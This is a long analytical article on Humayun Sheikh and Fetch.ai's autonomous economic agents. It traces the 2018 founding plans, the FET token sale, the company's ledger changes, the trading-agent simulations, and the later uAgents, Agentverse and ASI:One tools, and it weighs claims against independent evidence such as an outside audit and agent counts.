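# Humayun Sheikh and Fetch.ai's autonomous economic agents

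## What Fetch.ai proposed: the founding documents of 2018 and 2019

Humayun Sheikh is a British entrepreneur and the co-founder and chief executive of Fetch.ai, a technology company founded in Cambridge, England. Fetch.ai makes tools for building software agents, which are programs that pursue an owner's goals without instructions for each step. When the company launched publicly in 2018, its founders proposed an economy for these programs. Each agent would represent a person, a device or a business. It would search for other agents to buy from or sell to, agree on terms with them, and pay in a digital currency that Fetch.ai would issue.

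Zonebourse, a financial data site, lists three founders: Sheikh, Toby Simpson and Thomas Hain. Simpson, who had worked on artificial life and virtual worlds, became chief technology officer. Hain, a Sheffield professor who works on machine learning, became chief scientific officer. Sheikh also founded Uvue, a company offering drone surveillance to farms, and the idea for Fetch.ai seems to have come from drones. Outlier Ventures, an investment firm, had advised the project in secret for 14 months when it published the announcement *Meet our latest venture*. *Meet our latest venture* says the team turned to blockchains at the start of 2017 because it wanted something to support autonomous systems of drones.

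Outlier Ventures also describes Sheikh as a "founding investor in DeepMind", the AI company that Google later bought. The 2018 launch release, which the trade site Unlock carried, mentions only "original pioneers from DeepMind" on the team. Neither text gives a date, a sum or a share, and both come from people who wanted Fetch.ai to succeed. The investment may well be real, but these texts are weak evidence for it.

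Fetch.ai probably began as a project in 2016, took its present direction in early 2017, and became a company in 2018. The launch release gives 2016 as the founding date, and Jamie Burke, who runs Outlier Ventures, dated his firm's backing to the same year. The 14 months of advisory work and the turn to blockchains both point to about the beginning of 2017. The Gazette, the official public record, lists the British company, Fetch.AI Limited, as incorporated on 13 February 2018.

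*Token Overview* (Simpson, Meadows and Sheikh, 2019), published a year later for prospective buyers of the company's tokens, gives the fullest account of the plan. It is good evidence of what the three meant to build and how they thought the parts would fit together, but it can't establish that the parts work or that anyone wants them. They warn at the front that actual results might differ materially from their projections.

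### What an autonomous economic agent is

The plan relies on a few ideas from cryptocurrency. A ledger, in this context, is a record of transactions that many computers keep jointly, and a blockchain is one kind of ledger. A token is a unit of value whose ownership the ledger tracks; Fetch.ai's token is called FET. A smart contract is a program stored on the ledger that runs when someone sends it a transaction.

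The last condition separates agents from smart contracts. A smart contract can hold a payment and release it once a delivery arrives, but it can't look for a cheaper courier, because it acts only when it receives a message from outside. *Autonomous Economic Agents as a Second Layer Technology for Blockchains*, a 2020 paper by four Fetch.ai researchers including Minarsch and Hosseini, gave this as a reason for putting agents on top of ledgers, where they can take the initiative and trigger contracts.

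Fetch.ai defined an autonomous economic agent (AEA) as an intelligent agent that acts on its owner's behalf, with limited or no interference from the owner, and whose goal is to generate economic value. That goal separates AEAs from most other software agents, such as a program that sorts someone's email. A program that sells a person's spare storage space could be an AEA.

The same researchers cautioned that AEAs are "not to be equated with artificial general intelligence", and may have a very narrow aim and run on "simple conditional logic". A rule to buy if the price falls below ten would be enough. This is much more modest than the launch release, which promised a "Collective Super Intelligence" that would grow as people used the network. The definition also became narrower about whom agents could represent. Simpson had said at launch that they could represent people, machines "or themselves",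 and the 2019 paper still has agents making decisions on their own behalf, but by 2020 the definition gave every agent an owner.

### Three layers

The design has agents at the top, a search and messaging layer called the Open Economic Framework (OEF) in the middle, and a ledger underneath. Simpson and colleagues use an example to show what each layer is for. If a car's windscreen wipers are running, it is probably raining where the car is, and an agent in the car could sell that information as weather and road data without a new sensor.

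The OEF would first connect the car's agent with a customer. An agent would connect to one of the network's computers, or nodes, identify itself with a cryptographic key, and register a description of what it offered. The data itself would stay with the agent. A forecaster's agent could then query the register, find the car, and start negotiating a price. Beyond this directory, Simpson and colleagues pictured a "digital world" that would rearrange itself for each agent looking at it, placing markets relevant to one another close together whatever their physical distance. Nodes would charge for the services that made this possible. Simpson and colleagues referred readers to the company's 2018 Technical Introduction for the list of services, which includes search, advertising, and the ability to "move" around the digital world along several dimensions.

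One wiper reading is worth almost nothing, so a fee of even a few pence would exceed the value of the sale. This is why the founders cared so much about a ledger that was both fast and nearly free. Sheikh said in a 2019 statement, reported by the trade news site The Blockchain, that the ledger was for agents making large numbers of low-value transactions, such as trading data from a sensor. The reasoning about fees is sound, but the paper names no buyer for wiper data and no price, and a forecaster with radar and weather stations might not pay for it at all.

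The bottom layer was the "smart ledger", and its distinctive feature was "useful proof of work". A ledger without a keeper needs a rule for deciding who adds the next block of transactions. Under Bitcoin's rule, proof of work, computers race to solve a puzzle whose answer takes a lot of computing to find but is easy to check. The winner adds the block, and the answer has no other use. Fetch.ai's founders wanted that computing effort to produce something of value. In Bitcoin Magazine's *Achieving Truly Useful Proof of Work*, Simpson recalled that the idea began as "a sort of giant Tetris game" of working out which transactions don't touch the same resources, so that the network can run them side by side.

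By February 2019 the scheme had changed. Simpson and colleagues now described a version in which nodes would earn the right to add blocks by depositing tokens, a rule known as proof of stake. Between blocks, nodes would do the useful work and record it on a directed acyclic graph (DAG), a web of linked records that many computers can extend at once, whereas a blockchain grows one block at a time. Part of the work was Simpson's Tetris game, and the rest was running problem-solving programs for tasks such as navigation or face recognition. Each program's code would be on the ledger and its data on the DAG, and the nodes would keep a shared list of the best solution so far. Users would pay to run a program, and the fee would be split between the nodes that ran it and whoever had written it.

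The same system was to produce both predictions and trust scores. An agent could buy a prediction directly from a node, or benefit from one without requesting it when the OEF matched the agent with more suitable partners. Trust information would let the agent deal more quickly with unfamiliar agents.

The design looks least developed here. Nodes can easily compare two delivery routes, since the shorter one is better, so a "best solution so far" makes sense for routes. But nobody can check a trust score until the stranger has behaved well or badly, and the nodes have to agree on a number before then. The paper has no rule for how they would do so. Simpson and colleagues left the question of what the predictions would be worth to a buyer to economic modelling due later in 2019.

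### Why agents would need a market of their own

The launch release opens by describing the waste from idle hotel rooms and cars and from inefficient transport and energy networks. Sheikh blamed the way markets are organised. "Today's centralised systems and marketplaces result in siloes", he said, and nobody had the means to carry out complex economic activity across them. He proposed an open system in which AI handles both sides of a transaction. Outlier Ventures made the more political argument that a transport system with many owners can't depend on one company, because a central operator is a single point of failure and attack and leaves everyone else with a monopoly.

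Melvyn Weeks, a Cambridge economist and an adviser to Fetch.ai, supplied the theory in *The Evolution and Design of Digital Economies* (2018). Weeks started from a simple model of firm boundaries, the line between what a company does itself and what it buys from others. Buying requires finding a supplier, agreeing on terms, and making sure the supplier keeps to them. Where this is expensive, firms do the work in-house. If ledgers make it cheaper, some of that work should move out into markets, and markets should appear for things too small or too short-lived to trade today, like the wiper reading. Weeks also thought that a successful platform would need to do more than match buyers with sellers and execute smart contracts, which is roughly the gap that the predictions and trust scores were meant to fill.

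The argument depends mostly on whether its condition holds. An agent removes some costs but adds others, because its owner has to tell it what they want, check what it has done, and live with its mistakes. Economists call this the principal-agent problem. Weeks's paper discusses it, but finding out whether software agents make it better or worse requires building them and watching them trade.

The proposed solution is also somewhat at odds with the complaint about central operators. Every exchange on the network would need FET, and a single body, the Fetch.AI Foundation in Singapore, would issue the token and oversee both the protocol's development and the network's "fair and proper operation". Outlier Ventures answered that the foundation was a non-profit and that the patented technology would come under an open software licence. This partly addresses the problem, because anyone could copy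 the code, but the copy wouldn't come with Fetch.ai's users or its token.

### The token and who held it

Simpson and colleagues listed five main uses for FET. Agents would pay each other with it. Agents and nodes would put down a deposit in FET when they joined, to make it expensive to flood the network with bad ones. Holders would also need it to enter the digital world and to use the machine-learning programs on the ledger, and they could exchange it for the "operational fuel" that paid for computing time. FET would first exist on Ethereum, an established blockchain. When Fetch.ai's own main network opened, holders would convert it to the native version at roughly one for one.

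The foundation planned to cap the supply at 1,152,997,575 tokens. It set aside 20% for itself and 20% for founders, a category that included company shareholders and incentives for the core team. Advisers would get 10%, so half the supply would go to insiders. Another 15% would reward node operators. Sales to investors and the public accounted for 17.6%, and the foundation held back the remaining 17.4% for later release.

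The public part of the sale took place on 25 February 2019 on Binance Launchpad, a service of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and offered 6% of the tokens for up to $6 million. It sold out in 22 seconds, according to the company's release, *Fetch.AI raises $6m in successful token sale on Binance Launchpad*. The Block's *Fetch.AI ICO sells out in 'about 10 seconds'* (2019) attributes the shorter time to Binance's chief executive. Nearly 20,000 people placed orders, and 2,758 received tokens at $0.0867 each, with a limit of $3,000 per person. Private investors had paid about a fifth less the year before, $0.068 per token according to Binance. The rush is evidence of demand for the token but very little evidence of demand for agents, since the main network on which agents were to trade did not yet exist.

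At the public price, the whole supply was worth almost exactly $100 million, so the founders' group and the foundation each held about $20 million on paper. The founders' tokens were locked for three months, after which half would become available within the first year, around the time the main network was due. Simpson and colleagues wrote that the token would grow "in usage and adoption" as data, transport and other industries took up the network. Sheikh's forecast that agents will trade with one another on a huge scale is therefore also a forecast of demand for a token that the founders and the foundation own. Holdings and lock-ups like these are not unusual for a token sale, and they don't make the forecast wrong.

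The company and the token later separated. Fetch.AI Limited, the British company, entered administration, an English insolvency procedure, on 23 January 2024. According to the High Court judgment in *Wonop ApS v Simon Jagger & Ors* (Briggs, 2026), Wonop had sued the company for failing to pay it in FET, and in November 2023 won an order for $746,165.98 plus interest and costs. The company's only shareholder then declined to put in more money. The administrators sold the business for £1.27 million to Assmbl.AI, a company associated with the founder, and most of the price went back to the founder as a secured creditor. Wonop wanted to challenge the sale, but Briggs held that the administration had already ended and did not rule on the merits of its complaint.

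The administrators described the British company as "pre-revenue and very much in the development stage", which is the most telling detail about what Fetch.ai had achieved. This doesn't prove that nobody in the wider group had earned anything. ReSolve, the administrators' firm, described the company as an administrative arm that held patents and trademarks, and Fetch.ai replied in *CEO Humayun Sheikh Reaffirms Fetch.ai's Stability in Light of Recent Misreports* (2024) that the foundation and its token were carrying on as before. But the administrators said that the platform was also still in development, almost six years after a launch release described an early form of it as "already up and running".

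### The ledger that followed

The boldest promises of 2018 were about the ledger. The launch release claimed the design could scale to millions of transactions per second at close to zero cost. Simpson talked to Bitcoin Magazine about eventually reaching billions, though the system wasn't yet open to public testing. A forum post titled *Fetch.ai* reproduces what looks like an early company question-and-answer sheet, which describes the system as "an entirely new ledger technology" rather than a blockchain.

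A month after the *Token Overview*, the company announced a new way of reaching agreement in *The Fetch.AI Minimal Agency Consensus Scheme* (2019). Nodes would jointly generate a stream of random numbers that no single node could steer, and those numbers would determine who added the next block. The company recommended this as an energy-efficient "alternative to Proof-of-Work". Useful proof of work was still due that summer alongside the new scheme, according to the company text in Coindar's *Fetch.ai FET*, but it would no longer secure the network, which had been its original appeal.

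Fetch.ai also lowered its throughput figures. Jonathan Ward, its head of research, told The Blockchain that the ledger could handle 30,000 transactions per second on a single shard, one of several parts that process transactions in parallel. At that rate, even one million transactions per second would take 34 shards working together with no loss of throughput. The company had not yet benchmarked the new scheme on its test network.

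Simpson and colleagues had scheduled the main network for the end of 2019, and it launched that December, according to a company press release that CriptoNoticias (2020) published in Spanish. About 15 months later, on 31 March 2021 (*Fetch.ai Partners With Cosmostation to expand DeFi ecosystem*, 2021), Fetch.ai moved to "Mainnet 2.0", a ledger built with the Cosmos SDK, an off-the-shelf toolkit for making blockchains, and Tendermint, the proof-of-stake system that goes with it. Simpson had left the British company's board a month earlier, according to Companies House's *Filing history for FAI REALISATIONS 2024 LIMITED*, which gives no reason.

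*Fetch.ai Launches Mainnet v2.0 With Validators Including Outlier Ventures, Forbole, And InfStones* (2021), a release in Mondo Visione, presents the change as an upgrade. The main selling point is that FET could now move between Fetch.ai's ledger, other Cosmos-compatible chains and Ethereum. The random-number scheme was to carry over. The release gives no figure for transactions per second and doesn't mention useful proof of work. Thirty validators, the nodes that confirm blocks, ran the network at launch. Two years earlier, the company had looked forward to people joining from desktop PCs, though it had also said it would cap the number of nodes at first.

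By borrowing a ledger that other people had already tested, Fetch.ai showed that it could do without the part of its 2018 plan it had advertised as a world first. This was sensible engineering, and many projects would have done better to start there. The agents didn't need that part either. In 2020, Minarsch and colleagues had already described AEAs as a second layer over existing blockchains, with connections to more than one kind of ledger, and their test market settled its trades through a standard type of Ethereum smart contract.

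## The simulated market: what the agents did when tested

In 2019, the year of its token sale, Fetch.ai released the AEA framework, an open-source Python toolkit for building autonomous economic agents. The company's researchers then tested agents in a small simulated market called the trading agent competition. Nearly everything known about the test comes from papers by David Minarsch and his co-authors, who worked for Fetch.ai.

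### Inside an agent

An agent built with the framework is a core program plus packages that anyone can write. Connections link the agent to outside systems, such as a website or a ledger, and translate incoming data into messages the rest of the program can use. Protocols set out which messages two agents can exchange and in what order. Skills hold the business logic, mainly in handlers and behaviours. Handlers respond to messages, such as a request for a price, while behaviours start tasks without being prompted, such as searching for new sellers at regular intervals.

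None of these packages is supposed to be able to spend money. The agent's wallet contains the cryptographic keys that sign payments, and only the decision maker component has access to it. A skill that finds a deal has to submit it to the decision maker, which evaluates it against the owner's goals and then signs or rejects it. *Autonomous Economic Agent Framework* (Minarsch, Favorito and colleagues, 2022) describes the skills as competitors because several can respond to the same message with different suggestions.

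This design is sensible for an owner who wants to install a stranger's skill without giving it the keys. But skills can run almost any code, and the framework's integrity check only detects changes to a package, so it doesn't protect against a dishonest author. Minarsch and colleagues also call the decision maker "underdeveloped".

Since a smart contract can't take the initiative, an agent has to find the trading partner and start the deal. Minarsch and colleagues proposed in 2020 that agents then negotiate privately, off the ledger, and use a contract only for the final exchange. They accepted that a contract could in practice do much of the negotiating, but every offer and refusal would then stay on the ledger permanently, at a cost. They also hoped that agents would spare people the ledger's long addresses and multi-step procedures, where a mistake can lose money.

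### The rules of the game

At the start of each game, a program called the controller gives every agent some units of several goods, the same amount of money, and a set of preferences. The agents then trade in pairs until time runs out, and the highest score wins. No agent can see what the others hold or how they value it. Fetch.ai advertised a live version in Cambridge in July 2019, in which the goods were tickets to shows at a music festival and the prize pool was 10,000 FET.

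An agent's score, which economists would call its utility, is:

score = money + the sum, over all goods, of s × ln(quantity)

Here s is the weight the agent gives to a good, and ln is the natural logarithm. In the papers, each agent's weights add up to 1. The logarithm makes each extra unit of a good worth less than the one before, and an agent that runs out of a good takes a large penalty. Because each unit of money adds one point to the score, an agent can judge any trade by comparing its score before and after.

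Suppose a buyer has a weight of 0.5 for some good and holds two units. A third unit would add 0.5 × ln(3/2), or about 0.203, to its score. A seller with a weight of 0.2 and four units would lose 0.2 × ln(4/3), or about 0.058, by giving one up. Any price between those two figures benefits both sides, not counting the cost of making the trade. At a price of 0.13, each gains about 0.07.

This example treats money as divisible, but the competition's published rules allow only whole units. With weights that add up to 1, that would rule out almost every sale of a single unit, since a second or later unit is never worth as much as 1. *Trading Phase*, part of the competition's documentation, suggests an explanation, since its example weights add up to 100. On that scale the buyer gains 20.3 and the seller loses 5.8, so any whole-number price from 6 to 20 leaves both better off. If they also split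 a fee of 1, the default in *tac.agents.controller.base package*, the range shrinks to 7 to 19.

### From offer to settlement

A buyer's agent finds sellers through the directory in the Open Economic Framework. It sends one of them a call for proposal, which states what the buyer wants. The seller declines or replies with a proposal, meaning a set of goods and a price. The buyer can accept, decline or make a counter-offer. If the buyer accepts, the deal becomes final when the seller sends a matching accept. A seller's agent can start the same exchange by searching for buyers.

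The second accept is there because agents negotiate with several partners at once. A seller with one spare unit and three interested buyers can offer it to all three, then confirm one sale and decline the others. Without the second accept, each proposal would have to be a signed commitment, and the seller would have to count the unit as gone while it waited for the first buyer's answer. The drawback is that a buyer can accept an offer and still not get the goods.

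The trade then settles through an atomic swap, in which both halves of the exchange happen or neither does. In the version Minarsch and colleagues described in 2020, the buyer's acceptance includes its signature on the terms. The seller then signs a transaction that sends the terms and the buyer's signature to a smart contract. The contract checks the signatures and that the buyer has the money and the seller has the goods, then transfers both together.

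Neither side can therefore take what it was promised and refuse to pay. But this works only because the goods in the game are tokens on the same ledger as the money. A contract can't put a hotel room or a parcel into the same transaction as the payment, so the buyer would still have to trust the seller, or someone else, to deliver it.

### What happened in the runs

The simulation used ten agents: five "baseline" agents with a simple strategy and five that learned about prices as they went. The researchers ran it 103 times (apparently 103, not 10³), with new random starting conditions each time and a limit of 300 seconds per run.

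A baseline agent offers to buy or sell one unit at exactly what that unit is worth to it, so it gains only when it accepts another agent's proposal. Minarsch and colleagues compared the agents' scores with those at a theoretical equilibrium, where every good has a single price at which supply matches demand. On average, baseline agents still rose from 0.51 points below their equilibrium score to 8.251 points above it. Each made an average of 10.72 sales and 10.80 purchases, or about one trade every 14 seconds.

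The finishing figure is odd because the average over all ten agents shouldn't be able to beat the equilibrium score, although a single agent can by bargaining well. Money counts one for one toward the score, so the price of a trade only moves points between buyer and seller, and the total depends on who ends up with the goods. The equilibrium already puts the goods where they add the most, as long as nobody runs short of money. Minarsch, Hosseini and colleagues say in *Trading Agent Competition with Autonomous Economic Agents* (2021) that agents who bargain one to one should fall short of that efficiency.

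The baseline agents made up only half the market, but the price-learning agents scored even higher, so gains at the others' expense don't explain the baseline agents' scores. Most likely, the researchers calculated the benchmark on a different basis from the scores, though neither paper discusses the discrepancy. The rise of about 8.8 points is more reliable than the scores themselves, because the researchers subtracted the same benchmark from the starting and finishing scores, so it cancels out.

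### Learning what to charge

The 2021 paper compares the two strategies. For each good, a price-learning agent estimates how likely an offer is to succeed at each price from 0 to 20, in steps of 0.2. It updates the estimate after every acceptance or refusal and offers the price that seems most likely to succeed, given whether it is buying or selling. The printed algorithm probably differs from the code that ran, because it lowers one of the estimate's two parameters from 1 to 0 after the first success, and the formula is undefined at 0.

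| Average per agent | Baseline | Price-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Final score | 319.53 | 325.07 |
| Sales | 10.72 | 7.00 |
| Purchases | 10.80 | 6.93 |
| Price charged | 3.02 | 3.18 |

The price-learning agents traded about a third less, charged about 5% more, and finished 5.5 points ahead. Minarsch and colleagues infer that other agents rejected the price-learning agents' offers more often, but that each accepted offer earned more. The results fit this explanation, and the differences are too consistent across runs to be chance.

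I wouldn't expect the result to carry over to a market of more capable agents, however.

Five of each learner's nine possible partners were baseline agents, which gave their partner the whole gain from a trade whenever they proposed the price. The researchers report no runs in which every agent learned.

### How far the evidence goes

The baseline agents' design made it almost certain that their scores would improve. According to the code documentation, *tac.agents.participant.v1.base package*, an agent deciding whether a transaction is profitable has to "check that we gain score". It can still lose score occasionally, because the check assumes that all its other pending trades will go through. But a program that refuses every trade it expects to lose on will normally end up ahead. Minarsch and colleagues acknowledge that even a "dummy agent" that picks partners at random, and trades whenever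 it benefits, improves its score. The share of the possible gains that the agents captured would be a more demanding measure, but the odd benchmark makes that impossible to calculate from the published averages.

The test also left out one of the hardest parts of acting for somebody else, which is finding out what they want. The controller gave each agent an exact formula of its imaginary owner's preferences, so the runs couldn't test the principal-agent problem that Weeks had discussed. The researchers listed better ways of learning an owner's preferences as future work. The formula also values each good separately, so it can't represent a traveller who wants a flight only if a hotel room is also available.

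The results also do not show that agents can trade without a central operator. The number of runs and the baseline trade counts are identical in the 2020 and 2021 papers, so both almost certainly report the same simulation. According to the 2021 paper, the controller settled the trades, and agents had to rely on it as a "trusted third party". *Trading Agent Competition with Autonomous Economic Agents* (Minarsch, Favorito and colleagues, 2020), a shorter demonstration paper, likewise describes an "emulated" blockchain. The 2020 figures therefore probably come from runs without the smart contract that the 2020 paper describes.

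Fetch.ai did build a version with a real contract. *TAC skills ledger-based* explains how to run it on a Fetch.ai test network with free tokens, or on a private Ethereum test network with transaction fees set to zero. So the atomic swap was implemented, but running it on these networks doesn't show how agents would cope with real fees and delays.

The simulation had no human participants. Without a human error rate for comparison, it does not support the 2020 paper's claim that the agents avoided the mistakes a human might make. It supports the narrower claim that agents could find partners, keep several negotiations going, and complete trades without human intervention. The averages imply about 89 trades per run, and total sales match total purchases, as they should. The comparison of strategies also shows that the setup is useful for studying how trading rules perform against one another.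 The code is public, so researchers outside the company could repeat the work.

Fetch.ai later ran a trial with many more agents, a public competition called Agent Worlds, between October 2020 and February 2021. Participants downloaded a ready-made agent, connected it to a public source of weather or transport data, and offered the data for sale. Entrants had to deposit a small amount of cryptocurrency. Minarsch and colleagues report more than 2,000 agents and over 110,000 transactions, all settled on a Fetch.ai test network.

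This is better evidence than the simulation that the software could run outside the laboratory, on other people's machines, but it is much weaker evidence of a market for data. The researchers ran the only buyer, an agent that bought from every registered seller with the data it was searching for, and that data was already public. The search service was also still centralised.

The framework found users beyond Fetch.ai. Autonolas, a separate project, maintains its own version of the code and calls the original the "legacy AEA framework".

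## The tools in use: uAgents, Agentverse, DeltaV and ASI:One

Fetch.ai itself moved on from the AEA framework in early 2023, when it released uAgents, a simpler Python toolkit for building agents. Agentverse, a cloud service for hosting agents and searching for them, followed in March. In October the company announced DeltaV, a chat window where people could type a request and have an agent carry it out. In February 2025 it launched ASI:One, a language model and assistant that has since replaced DeltaV.

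*Fetch.ai: An Architecture for Modern Multi-Agent Systems* (Wooldridge, Bagoly, Ward and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how the tools fit together. Michael Wooldridge and one co-author work at the University of Oxford. The other three work at Fetch.ai, including Jonathan Ward, who spoke for the company about its ledger's speed in 2019. The paper is therefore a good guide to the design, but its praise for the platform comes partly from the company itself.

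### How a uAgent works

An agent starts from a seed phrase, a string of text its owner keeps secret. The toolkit derives a private key from the phrase, and the same phrase always gives the same key. That key controls the agent's address and its wallet. The owner can therefore move the agent to another computer without changing its identity, but anyone who learns the phrase can impersonate the agent and spend its money.

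The rest of the agent is mostly Python functions, each set to run on a timer, when a certain type of message arrives, or when the agent starts up or shuts down. *Fetchathon 2.0* (2024), a web page for a programming contest in Delhi, has a complete example of about twenty lines, in which one agent greets another every three seconds and the second greets it back.

These functions resemble the behaviours and handlers of the older AEA framework, but they have more direct access to the agent's keys. In that framework, only the decision maker could sign a payment, whereas in the code that Wooldridge and colleagues print for a courier's agent, the function that reads a job request also signs the bid. This code is easier to write, but a carelessly written or malicious function can commit the agent to a bad deal.

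An agent registers in the Almanac, a smart contract on Fetch.ai's ledger, so that other agents can find it. The Almanac lists each agent's address, the endpoint where it receives messages, and the protocols it supports. The agent pays a fee in FET, which deters fake registrations. It also signs a number that goes up with every registration, so nobody can reuse an old signature. An entry expires at a certain block on the ledger unless the agent renews it first, which keeps the register from filling up with agents that no longer run.

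Each protocol is a set of permitted messages, identified by a short code called a digest. An agent can search the Almanac for other agents that use a protocol with the same digest. For looser exchanges, Fetch.ai added a chat protocol that carries ordinary language, which Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of uagents* lists among the changes in version 0.22.0.

Agents sign their messages too. The recipient can check who sent a message and that nobody has altered it, but not whether its contents are true. An owner can also link an agent to a web domain, which helps to show who is behind it. Neither step tests whether an agent that offers packaging can provide it. Goenka, Pathak and Asthana (2026), in *TessIndex*, complain that claims of ability in agent registries are often "self declared, weakly verified". They have a reason to stress the problem because they are developing a competing identity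 system, but the Almanac's registration steps do not verify such claims.

### What Agentverse adds

An owner can run a uAgent on a home computer, but the agent stops when the computer shuts down. Agentverse runs agents on the company's cloud service and provides a code editor in the browser and logs for finding faults. For agents that run elsewhere and sometimes go offline, it provides a mailbox that keeps incoming messages until the agents reconnect.

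Agentverse also has a search engine that can filter agents by what they do and where they are. Wooldridge and colleagues explain that it searches a central copy of the Almanac's data because this is faster than querying the ledger. The Almanac remains the authoritative record, and developers can still query it directly.

### From DeltaV to ASI:One

DeltaV depended on a component called the AI Engine. According to *Introducing Fetch.ai*, a page in the company's older documentation, the AI Engine turned a typed request into an objective and selected the most suitable agent registered on Agentverse. Another page, *Introduction*, gives booking flights and arranging cleaning as examples.

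In November 2023, Imperial College London's *Imperial AI initiative I-X to collaborate with Fetch.ai on 'new AI economy'* called DeltaV Fetch.ai's "core product". But *Introducing Fetch.ai* calls it "primarily a developer tool" that let people interact with agents they had deployed.

Fetch.ai probably dropped DeltaV during 2025. In November 2024 it was still upgrading the AI Engine with newer language models (*Enhancements for Developers and Agents* (2024)), and on 24 February 2025 it announced better search in DeltaV (*Enhancing Engagement and Search* (2025)). The next day it launched the first ASI:One model (*Fetch.ai Inc. Introduces ASI-1 Mini* (2025)). By June, ASI:One's web version was running agents for users and showing their progress (*ASI:One Web Update 04/06/2025* (2025)). A second update that month let slow agents send their answers later, without the user having to ask again (*ASI:One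 Web Update 27/06/2025* (2025)).

*Back, Smarter, Faster, Agent-ier Than Ever. Welcome to the new Fetch.ai* (2026) lists the company's products as ASI:One for consumers, Agentverse for developers, and Fetch Business, where companies can verify and claim an official agent. These are still its main products in late 2026, and uAgents is still its toolkit for developers. The list no longer includes DeltaV, though Fetch.ai doesn't seem to have announced DeltaV's retirement or given a reason. The simplest explanation is that the company had two similar chat products and kept the one with its own language model.

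ASI:One mainly breaks a large request into parts and finds an agent for each. To organise a team-building event, for example, it would look for agents that handle venues, catering and calendars. DeltaV could already link several agents, so this is partly a difference of degree. ASI:One also stores more details about the user. VentureBeat's report on the launch of a test version in November 2025 said these details include favourite airlines, dietary needs and budgets.

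This is how Fetch.ai tries to find out what an owner wants, a problem the simulated market left out. Wooldridge and colleagues illustrate the problem with a flight from London to Delhi. A good human assistant would know not to book a nine-hour stopover in Moscow to save £10, but a traveller can't list every such rule in advance. They write that ASI:One "effectively solves" this problem, but they report no test of it. A current language model would probably avoid the Moscow stopover. Choosing between two reasonable flights for a particular person is harder, and a fair test would compare the assistant's choices with people's own.

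### A parcel from Cambridge to London

In the paper's main example, a user in Cambridge asks ASI:One to get a fragile package to Liverpool Street in London by 5 p.m. the same day. ASI:One infers that the package needs professional packing first and searches Agentverse for a business near the user's office. The packaging firm's agent asks for the item's size and weight, and ASI:One relays the question to the user and returns the answer. The user approves the quote of 7 FET.

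ASI:One then gives the job to a logistics agent, which announces it to all the courier agents that use the same auction protocol. Each courier agent works out whether it can make the delivery and, if so, replies with a price, an estimated time and a signature. The logistics agent rejects any bid with an invalid signature.

It then sends the remaining bidders' addresses to a reputation agent, which collects reviews from the web and has a language model turn them into trust scores. After weighing price, speed and reputation, the logistics agent proposes a courier who can deliver by 4:30 p.m. for 25 FET. The user approves this payment too. The logistics agent accepts the bid and puts the 25 FET into escrow, a smart contract that holds the money until it receives confirmation of the delivery and then pays the courier.

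The agents therefore run the auction alone, but the user authorises both payments. That seems sensible for a valuable package, and Fetch.ai's definition of an autonomous economic agent allows it.

The example shows how the parts are meant to connect, but Wooldridge and colleagues report no real deliveries, costs or failure rates. Some of the most important code is also a placeholder. The function that gathers reviews returns an ellipsis instead of reviews, the trust score is another ellipsis, and the courier's method for pricing a job is missing. Wooldridge and colleagues acknowledge that they deliberately kept the code at a high level.

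The printed code also has a security gap. The courier's signature covers the price, estimated time and courier's name, but not the job. On its own, a signed bid for a short trip across Cambridge could pass for a bid to drive to London. Adding a job number to the signed data would fix this.

A parcel can't go through the atomic swap that settled trades in the simulated market. Escrow is a reasonable substitute because the courier knows that the money is there, and the user knows that the courier doesn't have it yet. The harder problem is that somebody has to tell the contract that the parcel has arrived, and Wooldridge and colleagues don't specify who. The user could pay for a broken parcel if the courier confirms delivery, or the courier could deliver a parcel safely and never receive the money if the user has to confirm.

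### What an outside audit found

Agentverse has no service for settling such disputes, according to *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (Dey and Viradecha, 2026). Robin Dey and Panyanon Viradecha, of OpenHub Research in Thailand, audited the platform in early 2026 and tested its API, the interface through which other programs use it. Fetch.ai's documentation listed about 204 API endpoints, each performing one function, such as starting an agent or fetching its logs. With a standard access token, 29 worked fully and another 15 needed particular credentials or extra information.

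The other 160 were not necessarily broken. Dey and Viradecha tested the endpoints by category and found that some existed but required further authentication. Most of the newer endpoints for managing individual hosted agents returned "not found" errors because Fetch.ai had documented them before making them available.

The audit also lists 62 missing capabilities, many of them standard on large cloud services. For example, a hosted agent's code has to fit in one file, and the agent can't run as several copies when demand rises. Other items are more speculative, such as letting agents borrow computing time against future income. Dey and Viradecha are comparing Agentverse with the platform they would like to see by 2030, rather than with what Fetch.ai has promised.

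For an economy of agents, the findings on payment and trust matter most:

| Function | Status in early 2026 |
|---|---|
| Payment | Available by card, stablecoin or FET |
| Reputation | A star rating and a count of interactions |
| Dispute resolution | Absent |
| Insurance | Absent |
| Automated pricing | Absent |

The delivery example needs a reliable trust score and some remedy for a broken parcel, and developers would have to supply both themselves.

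Payment has progressed further. The founders had planned for every exchange on the network to use FET, but agents can now also take cards through the payment company Stripe, or USDC, a stablecoin designed to hold a steady value against the US dollar. VentureBeat reports that Visa is also a payment partner and that users can set spending limits or require their approval for each purchase. An agent that sells its services by card still needs some FET for the Almanac's fee, but its customers need none. More trade between agents would therefore create less demand for the token than the original plan implied.

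The audit has limits. Dey and Viradecha based their response times on ten requests per operation from a single location, and they used AI tools to explore the API and prepare the paper. Fetch.ai has also kept changing the platform. Dey and Viradecha are sympathetic to the platform, describing its gaps as "a roadmap" and thanking the Fetch.ai Foundation's team, though they state that they worked independently. Their sympathy makes their praise less persuasive but their list of missing features more credible.

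The audit contradicts the 2025 paper on security. Wooldridge and colleagues write that each hosted agent runs in an isolated environment, which reduces the risk of leaking passwords and access keys. Dey and Viradecha found no sandbox isolation, the technical barrier that would keep one agent's code away from another's. An outside test of an API can't easily reveal how a company separates programs on its servers, so Fetch.ai may have isolation that they couldn't see. Dey and Viradecha have better evidence on stored secrets, such as access keys for other services. Agentverse shares these among all the agents in an account, so one badly written agent could expose keys meant for another.

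### How many agents, and how many customers

Fetch.ai claimed "nearly 3 million active agents" in *The Dawn of the Age of Agents* (2025), a company post from November. VentureBeat reported more than two million that month, and another company page, *ETHGlobal New Delhi* (2025), gives 2.7 million. Dey and Viradecha report only 36,338 registered agents in March 2026, and even two million is about 55 times that number. Their figure comes from Michael Kantor, who compared several agent registries and, according to Dey and Viradecha, queried the Almanac directly.

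Kantor and Fetch.ai are probably counting different things. Almanac entries expire, so Kantor's figure may cover only current registrations, while the company's may include every agent ever created. Fetch.ai could also be counting personal assistants, or the thousands of brand names that, according to VentureBeat, it reserved before the brands had joined. But a total that included old agents and reserved names would not be a count of active agents. Kantor's figure is the better guide to how many agents are registered, since its source is at least known and Fetch.ai doesn't define "active".

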